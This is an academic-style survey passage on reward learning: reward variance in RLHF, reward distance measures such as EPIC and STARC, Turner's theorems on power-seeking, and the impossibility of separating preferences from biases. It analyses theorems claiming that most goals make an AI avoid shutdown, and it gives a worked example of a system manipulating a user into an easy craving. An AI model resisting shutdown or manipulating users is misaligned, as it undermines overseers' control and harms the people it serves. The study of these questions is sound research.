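Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers sampled from the model. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely, so it changes the model slowly when all the likely answers have nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

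Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change reward variance, because the constant cancels when we subtract the mean, but doubling the rewards quadruples it. Razin and colleagues therefore put all rewards on the same scale before comparing them. The variance can still be low after rescaling if the large differences in reward involve answers the language model never writes. Suppose a reward model gives −5 to gibberish, 1 to a mediocre answer and 1.01 to an excellent one. It ranks them perfectly, but a language model that never writes gibberish will learn very slowly from it.

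In the main experiment, an existing reward model played the part of people's true preferences. Razin and colleagues trained five other reward models on its choices, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the language model they were about to tune, Pythia-2.8B. A sixth reward model kept the true order of all answers but squeezed the gaps between them. They then tuned Pythia with each of the six, and with the true reward itself:

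| Reward used for tuning | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entirely on Pythia's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on none of Pythia's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True order with squeezed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

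The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation than either, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, and the negative sign for accuracy is partly due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and uninformative. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where an imperfect reward can eventually lower the true reward.

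Reward variance depends on which answers a language model tends to write, so the same reward model can suit one language model and not another. When Razin and colleagues tuned several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best results. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the language model can't capture these differences.

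### Distances between reward functions

Researchers often test a reward-learning method on a known reward and measure how close the learned one comes. The obvious measure, the typical difference between the two rewards at each step, can put a reward with the opposite goal much closer to the original than one with exactly the same optimal behaviour. In the A–B–G example, shaping changes the rewards for the two steps from 0 and 1 to 9 and −9 without changing the optimal behaviour. The differences are 9 and 10, so the root-mean-square distance is about 9.5. Rewards of 0 and −1 would make the agent avoid G, but their distance from the original is only about 1.4.

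Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores both shaping and the unit. EPIC first replaces each reward function by a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *S* and *S′* are states drawn independently at random, and *A* is a random action. Raising the potential of *s* lowers the reward for leaving *s* and the average reward for leaving *s* by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the potential cancels. The potential of *s′* cancels in the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

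Suppose moving to G from A or B has a reward of 1, even though the agent can't jump from A to G, and every other step has a reward of 0. If the three states are equally likely, the average reward is 1/3 from A, 1/3 from B and 0 from G, and 2/9 overall. The standard reward for A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 1/3 − 0.9 × 2/9 = −0.23, and for B to G it is 1 + 0 − 1/3 − 0.2 = 0.47. After shaping, the averages are 3.33 from A, −6.67 from B and 3 from G, and −0.11 overall. The shaped reward of 9 for A to B becomes 9 − 6 − 3.33 + 0.1 = −0.23, and the shaped reward of −9 for B to G becomes −9 + 2.7 + 6.67 + 0.1 = 0.47. The standard rewards are therefore exactly the same before and after shaping.

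EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of steps, and defines the distance as

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on the unit, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for rewards with a correlation of −1.

EPIC can distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the current environment, because it allows for new environments. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid beside a cliff. Both rewards lead the agent along the same path if it never slips, but if it might slip, only one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to keep away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

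The measured distance depends on which steps the researchers include. Gleave and colleagues tested a reward they called Mirage in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert's routes never go near that spot, and on steps from those routes the distance from Mirage to the true reward was 0.00005. It was 0.017 on steps from random movement and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. An agent trained on Mirage got a true return of −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward, so the first two distances were badly misleading.

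Mirage was designed to produce a misleading distance, and EPIC worked better on ordinary rewards. Four learned rewards ranked in the same order of distance under all three sets of steps. Agents trained on the two with distances of 0.1 or less did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the two with distances of 0.4 or more did poorly. Gleave and colleagues also prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance. The multiple includes a factor *K*, which is large if an optimal agent often takes steps that are rare in the data. With Mirage and the expert's routes, *K* is so large that the bound is useless.

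### Objections to EPIC, and its successors

EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, such as the jump from A to G. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is unreliable for such steps, because no training data cover a robot that teleports across a room. Suppose a network has learned the right rewards for every possible step but assigns −20 to the jump. The standard rewards for the two real steps then change from −0.23 and 0.47 to 8.87 and 2.57. If we correlate only those two steps, the distance from the true reward goes from 0 to 1, although no agent in this environment could ever receive the −20.

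Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states for these averages, so it mostly evaluates rewards on steps that are possible or nearly possible. It still cancels shaping. However, researchers need a model of the environment, and the distance is less informative about environments where different steps are possible. DARD seems worth these drawbacks for a robot arm whose mechanics will stay the same.

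Another successor, STARC (Standardized Reward Comparison; Skalse and others, 2024), also treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute an action's average reward among its outcomes. When half the customers are at home, STARC assigns zero distance between the two explanations of the courier's doorbell ringing, whereas EPIC assigns a positive distance. Which measure is right depends on whether the proportion at home might change. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below, so a large distance also implies a real difference in behaviour. But the best-performing versions require the value of each state under some policy. In a large environment, estimating those values can take about as much computation as learning a policy, the step that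 direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

Nyanhongo and colleagues point out another problem with EPIC and DARD: data usually cover only a small share of the steps that the averages require. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of start and finish, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 different steps. Suppose we have data only for A to B and B to G, and calculate EPIC's averages from those. The original reward then gives 0.45 and −0.45, and the shaped one gives −8.1 and 0. The distance between these two equivalent rewards is therefore 1, the maximum. Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds further averages to reduce such errors. In tests that included the game StarCraft II, rewards inferred from the same agent came out more alike under SRRD than under the earlier distances, and rewards inferred from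 different agents came out less alike.

Researchers also inspect rewards by eye, but a plot of raw rewards depends on the arbitrary choice as much as numerical distance does. Before plotting a reward, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest searching its shaped versions for the simplest one, such as the one whose rewards have the smallest average magnitude. On a grid with a single goal, this recovered something close to the original reward even after random shaping. With learned rewards, some noise remained that no potential could remove, which suggests that it was real error rather than shaping.

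Choosing the simplest version is still a convention, though. If we measure size on the two forward steps alone, the original reward for A–B–G totals 1. A potential of 1 at B changes the rewards to 0.9 and 0, which total 0.9. A plot of this "simpler" reward would make the agent appear to want to reach B but not G.

### Theorems about "most" goals

Some arguments about AI don't depend on knowing which goal a system has, because their premise is that most goals would lead to the same behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021 version, Turner, Smith et al.) proves the best-known result of this kind: in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

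Suppose a delivery robot can turn left towards one customer or right towards a junction where it can choose between two others, and all three are equally far away. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the customers, and four of them put the highest reward on the right. The theorem generalises this count to any reward function over states. If the right-hand option contains a copy of everything the left-hand option offers, at least as many rearrangements of the function's values favour right as favour left. "Most" refers to this comparison among the rearrangements of each reward function.

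The copy's timing matters. If the right-hand customers are one step further away, with γ at 0.9 and rewards of 10, 9.5 and 9.2, all six arrangements favour turning left. A second version of the theorem covers agents that optimise only for long-run average reward, so a delay of a few steps makes no difference. That version supports the claim about shutdown because a system that has been switched off stays in one state, while a running one can usually settle into any of many states.

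Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, as the best return available from it, averaged over a distribution of rewards and put on a standard scale:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

If the robot stays with the customer it chooses, and each customer's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the point before the left-hand customer has a power of 1/2 and the junction on the right has 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. These numbers require rewards that depend only on the state. With shaped rewards, we could add the same potential to every reward in the distribution and change the average return from either point by any amount without changing the robot's choices. Shaping does not change the count of arrangements, because it leaves each reward's optimal actions the same.

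The count also depends on an arbitrary choice of how much weight each reward gets. Suppose we split delivery to the left-hand customer into three outcomes, one each for the front door, the back door and the garage. With two outcomes on the right, the highest of the five rewards is now on the left in three fifths of the arrangements, so the majority has moved to the left even though the roads are the same. Defenders of the theorem can reply that no sensible description gives a switched-off machine as many outcomes as a running one. That reply is reasonable for rewards over states of the world, but it fails for rewards that can depend on the whole history of the agent's commands, including commands that have no effect after shutdown. In a world without chance, every first move then leads to equally many histories, so no first move is optimal for more rewards than another.

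There is a larger gap between a count of rewards and the probability that a trained system seeks power. Developers don't pick a rearrangement at random, and their training procedures make some goals more likely than others. If they train a system on many cases in which accepting shutdown is the right answer, the minority of rewards that favour shutdown may be much more likely than their number suggests. Using the theorem to forecast power-seeking therefore requires a separate argument that training makes the rearrangements roughly equally likely.

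Real systems aren't optimal either, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they are. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that if some rewards send it left, rearranging them can send it right. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 turns left 67% of the time if the left-hand customer has the reward of 3, 24% if that customer has 2, and 9% if that customer has 1. It is more likely to turn right in four of the six arrangements, as the optimal robot was. A robot that seeks the lowest reward also turns right in four of the six. The result doesn't apply to a robot that turns left whatever the rewards are, because that robot isn't retargetable. The extension covers many more kinds of agent, but it still relies on counting arrangements of rewards, so the objections about weights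 and descriptions still apply.

### The check, measurement by measurement

In the table, "constants" means a separate constant for each prompt, and "unit" means multiplying all of a reward function's values by the same positive number.

| Measurement | Unaffected by | Changed by | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within a prompt | Constants, unit, anything that keeps the order | Nothing that preserves order, even when the change matters for training | Report reward variance for the language model to be tuned |
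| Ties margin in RewardBench 2 | Constants, unit | Bending the scale | State the assumed choice curve |
| Average reward of one language model | – | Constants, unit | Compare two language models on the same prompts, in a stated unit |
| Fixed cut-off | – | Constants, unit | Measure from the average for the same prompt, or anchor the scale |
| Ranking across prompts | Unit | Constants | Collect cross-prompt comparisons or absolute labels |
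| Sum of reward models, within a prompt | Constants | Separate units | Rescale each model on a published set of answers |
| Lowest of several scores | – | Constants, separate units | Centre and rescale each model, or use ranks |
| Reward variance | Constants | Unit | Put all rewards on one scale first |
| Numerical distance, or a plot of raw rewards | – | Shaping, unit | Convert to a standard version first |
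| EPIC distance | Shaping, unit | Redistribution among outcomes, choice of steps | Use broad data, and report the distance for several sets of steps |
| Power of a state | – | Shaping, unit, weights on rewards | State which rewards are allowed and how they are weighted |
| Share of rewards that favour an action | Shaping or rescaling each reward | Weights on rewards, description of states | Repeat the count under other weights and descriptions |

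## Can preferences be separated from mistakes in pursuing them?

A club chess player has lost twenty games in a row. She may want to win but play badly, or she may be losing on purpose, like a parent who lets a child win. The methods described so far assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, so if she makes losing moves more often than winning ones, they imply that she wants to lose.

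To allow for people who are systematically bad at getting what they want, we have to infer how a player chooses as well as what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Let π be the player's policy, meaning the move she would make in every position. A planner-reward pair (*p*, *R*) fits her if *p*(*R*) = π.

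What we conclude about her goal depends on which planners we consider likely:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

Suppose 99% of club players want to win, and 10% of those are weak enough to lose twenty games in a row. The other 1% want to lose and always do. The probability that our player wants to win is then 0.099/(0.099 + 0.01), or about 91%. If only 1% of the players who want to win are that weak, the probability falls to about 50%. We can't determine which figure to use from her own games, and we can't calculate the probability without some figure for *P*(*p*).

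### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so more data could not help. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Assumptions about the planner are also hard to refute, because any planner that can produce the policy does so for at least one reward function.

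Here are five pairs that fit the chess player. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What her mistakes cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Makes her usual moves whatever the reward | Nothing |
| To make exactly the moves she makes (1 for each, 0 for any other) | Takes the highest immediate reward | Nothing |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes (−1 for each, 0 for any other) | Takes the lowest immediate reward | 1 on every move |
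| To lose | Pursues losing as badly as a weak player pursues winning | Depends on the position |
| To win | Plays with a weak player's blind spots | Depends on the position |

The pair in the fourth row comes from flipping two signs in the fifth. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what *p* would do. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is the policy we started with.

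A system designed to help her can't do much if it makes no assumptions about her planner. Suppose it must choose one of two moves on her behalf, and each move could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Whichever it chooses, that move could be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards. For any policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret (the return it gives up compared with the best policy) is at least half of the largest regret possible.

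### Why more environments don't help

The ambiguities in earlier sections often shrink when the observer can change the environment. Moving the walls of a maze shows whether an agent that always takes the best route cares about a second square. We might try the same with the chess player by letting her resign on the first move. Someone who wants to lose should resign, so if she plays on, she seems to want to win.

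That conclusion assumes she is competent enough to see that resigning is a way to lose. Without that assumption the test is useless, because the sign-flipped pair makes the same predictions in every environment *w*:

$$(-p)(w, -R) = p(w, R)$$

If she declines to resign, pays for lessons and cries after a defeat, the sign-flipped theory explains all of this as mistakes by someone who wants to lose. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour that a planner produces. We rightly find this theory absurd, but only because of our view of how people work, which the observations alone don't contain.

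### The appeal to simplicity

The usual remedy for results like this one, which show that no method can learn without assumptions, is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out a theory on which someone gets everything exactly backwards, even though such a theory looks contrived.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Let *K* be that length. From a program for any pair that fits, we can get a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become one for a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and do this". If *c* is the length of the extra instructions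 at each stage, then for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p, R) + 2c$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit. A pair and its sign-flipped version also have almost the same length, since a few instructions convert one into the other.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of the chess player and every other account takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which a handful of basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both signs, add little to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, and the theorem holds only for languages that do.

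The results so far are proved, but they don't show that simplicity favours a degenerate pair over the sensible one. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its program, so if the sensible pair and a degenerate one differ by 50 bits, the prior favours the shorter by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Which one it favours depends on the length of the sensible pair, about which Armstrong and Mindermann offer a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

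Their main argument is that the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely how large a mistake the person is making in every situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people has to specify how much of each price comes from bias and how much from taste. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because they set the size of the mistake to zero in every situation or to one in every situation.

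People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a sensible account depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, recording those judgements takes extra bits.

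A good objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program for someone's behaviour might itself use her goals and planning. A table of a chess computer's move in every position would be astronomically long, whereas "search this many moves ahead and maximise this score" is short. The shortest program for the computer's policy therefore already contains its goal, and each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a wrapper, which makes it slightly longer. If people are like chess computers in this way, favouring simplicity would select a sensible pair over the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting a person's goals from her behaviour, despite centuries of trying. But nobody has written down the shortest program for a person's behaviour either, so I don't put much weight on that failure.

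The objection doesn't address the sign-flipped pair. "Maximise the score" and "minimise the negative of the score" are about equally long, and which is shorter may depend on whether the language has a shorter command for finding the largest item or the smallest. In physics, it usually does no harm to leave open which of two theories is right if they make the same predictions. Here the choice matters because we want to act on the reward, and the two rewards are opposites.

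### Better measures of simplicity

One possible fix is to count running time as well as length. With 30 legal moves, the planner in the second row of the table takes about 30 times as long as just making the move, because it has to check every legal move against the policy to find the one with a reward of 1. But common measures add only the logarithm of the running time, so the penalty is about five bits. The pair in the first row has no penalty, since its planner doesn't use the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in half of all positions and the second in the rest.

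A more promising measure rewards capable planning. We could credit an agent with a goal only if achieving it as well as the agent does requires a policy much more complex than the goal itself. Complexity has to include running time, because a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game if it had enough time.

This measure works well for a grandmaster. The goal "win at chess" gets a lot of credit because it is short and no short, fast program wins as often as the grandmaster does. Three other goals get no credit. Every policy achieves the goal of wanting nothing equally well, the goal of making exactly the grandmaster's moves is as complex as the policy itself, and a program that resigns at once is better at losing than the grandmaster is.

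The player who has lost twenty games is a harder case. A program that resigns at once would lose as often as she does and win as often as she does, so neither losing nor winning gets credit as her goal. The measure can reject degenerate accounts of capable agents because it assumes that they pursue their real goals well, but this assumption gives no answer for someone who makes large mistakes.

### Predicting people and improving on them

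In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, and he doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour.

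His reason is that machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of the chess player would make the same mistakes she does and lose. To help her win, a system has to separate the parts of her play to keep from the parts to discard, and making its predictions more accurate doesn't help with that. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but he doesn't expect them to be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

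It also isn't obvious that an ideal version of the person exists. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer to the question of what the human brain optimises is reproductive success, which doesn't tell us what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further risk for a system that acts on what it infers. Suppose the system assigns a 99% probability to a user's current preferences being her real ones, and leaving her alone would satisfy them to a value of 50. It could instead manipulate her into a craving that is easy to satisfy. The system assigns a 1% probability to her behaviour after the manipulation reflecting her real preferences, in which case the result is worth 100. Otherwise it is worth 49.8. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 ≈ 50.3, which is more than 50, so the system does it. If she also makes mistakes when left alone, the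 system has even more reason to intervene.

### Assuming particular biases

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which observation can't supply, about which goals are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong.

The most direct approach is to write known biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this with Bayesian inference. They start with a range of possible preferences and departures from rationality, including false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and favour the combinations that make the person's choices likely.

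*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a familiar example of a preference reversal. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. An agent with a constant discount rate ranks the two options the same way both times. If it is also Boltzmann-rational, it picks the option it values less at most half the time, so the probability of ten such reversals in a row is at most one in a thousand. A hyperbolic discounter who weights a reward *t* days away by 1/(1 + 0.2*t*) values the $100 and $110 at 14.3 and 15.3 initially, and at 100 and 91.7 thirty days later. This agent would reverse nearly every time if its other errors were rare, so ten reversals in a row would strongly favour the hyperbolic model over the constant-rate one.

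The data do not show that the reversal is a mistake. Someone might enjoy having money today, in which case taking the $100 is what she wants. Evans and colleagues' approach can identify which mathematical form fits a person's choices, but the modeller decides which part of the formula to call preference and which to call bias.

A system that assumes the wrong bias can infer strange preferences. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after many late nights. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A system that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and try to help by deleting the draft so that the student can write it again.

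When an observer has the right model of a person's bias, an irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with two prizes in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her move doesn't show her preference. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the prize she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn her preference from a single step.

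### Learning the biases

Since nobody has a full list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting, who moved around a grid of rewards and penalties. The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function as inputs and produced a policy.

To escape the impossibility result, they had to assume that each person plans in the same way in similar environments. Even then, the network could explain someone who maximises a reward as someone who minimises its opposite. So they added one of two further assumptions:

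- **Some rewards are known.** The network first learns the person's planner on tasks where the researchers know the reward. They then hold the planner fixed and search for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour on other tasks.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network learns the planner and the rewards together, with a pull towards optimal planning.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results much more than learning the planner helped. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, systems will need a middle ground between learning everything and building in known biases. Better networks could reduce the harm from inaccurate planning, but the extra assumptions would still be needed.

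Known rewards are sometimes easy to find. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player serving, who can reasonably be assumed to value winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. We can then learn something about the player's thinking from the serves. Similarly, we could assume that our chess player wants to win when she plays for prize money, and learn her blind spots from those games. If she loses casual games more often than those blind spots explain, she probably cares less about winning them. This inference fails if she plays differently when relaxed, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

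A weaker assumption is that people get better at pursuing what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. The learner need only be "no-regret", meaning roughly that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. From this, the observer can infer which action she prefers in each state, and so can rule out that a player whose results steadily improve wants to lose. In general the observer can't infer anything more about her preferences, so, as with a courier who never errs, we can't tell a mild preference from an intense one. Assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational gives guarantees about the size of rewards too, with errors that depend on how often she visits each state. But this is an odd assumption about someone who is still learning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational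 learner would need to know the exact value of every action.

### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what can be inferred from a policy, so evidence about how someone reaches her decisions could add information. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he probably will. Both explanations fit her call, even though the rewards they attribute to her are exact opposites in this hand.

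If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This would work as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" tracks her chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no labels, so someone would have to work out what each one stands for.

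*Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (tsvibt, 2022) points out that humans have many built-in drives that influence behaviour, but no clear component that constitutes their values. Even a well-understood signal needs interpreting. Suppose a quantity in Alice's brain rises with her expected winnings, and she picks whatever raises it. We would call it desire, but the same wiring would also fit a dread that she perversely seeks out. Choosing desire relies on the assumption that people generally pursue what they desire, which hardly anyone would dispute but which is still normative.

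Armstrong takes this to mean that having preferences is an interpretation we adopt, not a fact about the world. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that people adopt similar interpretations because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. In his view, a superintelligent observer that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude that humans are fully rational, and would not be wrong. The commenter Veedrac replies that a person is a physical being, not an arbitrary program. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, including some that give hotter things lower numbers, yet some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, there may be a fact about what someone likes even if many reward functions fit her behaviour.

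Veedrac seems right that something other than behaviour might determine a preference. The theorem shows only that behaviour doesn't, because many pairs fit it. But we can tell a thermometer that runs backwards from an ordinary one because we have other ways to check what is hot. To do the same for preferences, we would need an independent account of what pleasure or wanting consists of, and Veedrac's appeal to emotional states assumes that we have one.

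### Borrowing assumptions from language models

Nobody has to write down all these assumptions if a system can learn them from human writing. If Garry Kasparov makes a weak move in a $700,000 match against a computer, readers assume it is a mistake, but if he makes the same move against his young daughter, they suspect he is letting her win. Language models trained on large amounts of text have learned to draw the same distinctions and can identify what further information would help.

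This is probably the most practical of the replies, and it is consistent with the theorem because its assumptions come from people, not from the behaviour under study. Those assumptions also limit it, since the model will reflect people's disagreements about what is rational, weighted by who wrote the text and who trained the model. The model also works from descriptions, so somebody has to put the behaviour into words, and a description such as "he let her win" already includes a judgement about motive. If another system then acts to satisfy the goals in the model's output, it may gain by interpreting words such as "flourishing" to cover whatever is easiest to achieve.

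### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

No realistic planner will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate work out, for the standard models, what happens when an observer infers a reward using one model of behaviour while the person follows another.

The engineers can give the Boltzmann model the wrong value of β, the chooser's reliability, and still rank every policy correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards they infer for the courier. No other error preserves the whole ranking. If the engineers need only the best policy, the model can be wrong in many more ways, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. They could still infer the right road from a courier who takes the worse one on 40% of shifts, however much worse it is. They could not infer the right moves from the losing chess player, because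 her most common move in many positions is a bad one.

An observer who assumes that people never err treats a person's actions as exactly the set of best actions. If the actions differ from that set at all, the observer will infer the wrong preferences.

Errors about the discount rate are more dangerous. Suppose the courier's rate is 0.9 but the engineers assume 0.91. The right-hand road returns 0.5 more to her than the left, and the engineers set the left-hand return at 0. Rewards of −90.5 for the empty road and 100 for the far delivery fit her driving perfectly at their assumed rate, since −90.5 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.5. At her real rate the same rewards return −90.5 + 90 = −0.5, which makes the left-hand road the better choice. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate or in the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a reward at least 0.5 away from the true one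 on a scale from 0 to 1, where two rewards 0.5 apart are almost unrelated.

As with transfer to new environments, this worst case requires extreme rewards. With rewards between −5 and 5, the same error could reverse the engineers' conclusion only if the courier were nearly indifferent between the two roads.

Near-indifference also explains why small errors in the observed behaviour can matter. A courier who gains 0.01 by turning right turns right on 50.25% of shifts, while one who loses 0.01 does so on 49.75%. Their preferences are opposite, but their behaviour differs by only 0.5 percentage points, and the sampling error after a thousand shifts is still about 1.6 points. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can rule out such reversals of preference. They add that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be rare in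 practice, and that a natural response would be to require rewards to have some minimum size.

These theorems concern possible errors, and experiments give some idea of which errors occur in practice. According to Skalse and Abate, tests of many models from behavioural psychology confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

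## Can what a model wants be separated from what it believes?

Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10% may hate getting wet, or may think that rain is likely. The losing chess player's goal was hard to separate from her mistakes in pursuing it. What an agent wants is similarly hard to separate from what it believes, even if it always maximises expected utility, because its choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by utilities.

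### Trading probability against utility

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability the agent gives to each state *s* of the world, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of action *a* in that state. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Now multiply each probability by a positive factor *k*(*s*), chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to 1, and divide the utilities in that state by the same factor:

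$$\sum_s \big[k(s)\,p(s)\big]\,\frac{u(a,s)}{k(s)} = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Every action keeps the same expected utility, so no choice changes. Suppose getting wet lowers the umbrella owner's utility by 30 and carrying the umbrella lowers it by 2. If she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella at home lowers her utility by 3 on average, so she takes it. She would also take it if she thought the chance of rain was 50%, getting wet lowered her utility by 6, and carrying the umbrella lowered it by 0.4 in the rain and 3.6 in dry weather. The average loss is still 3 for leaving it and 2 for taking it.

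In the second account, carrying an umbrella is nine times as annoying on a dry day as on a wet one. We could rule out this account by assuming that carrying one is equally annoying in any weather. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from its choices. He relied on a similar assumption, that an outcome has the same utility whichever state occurs.

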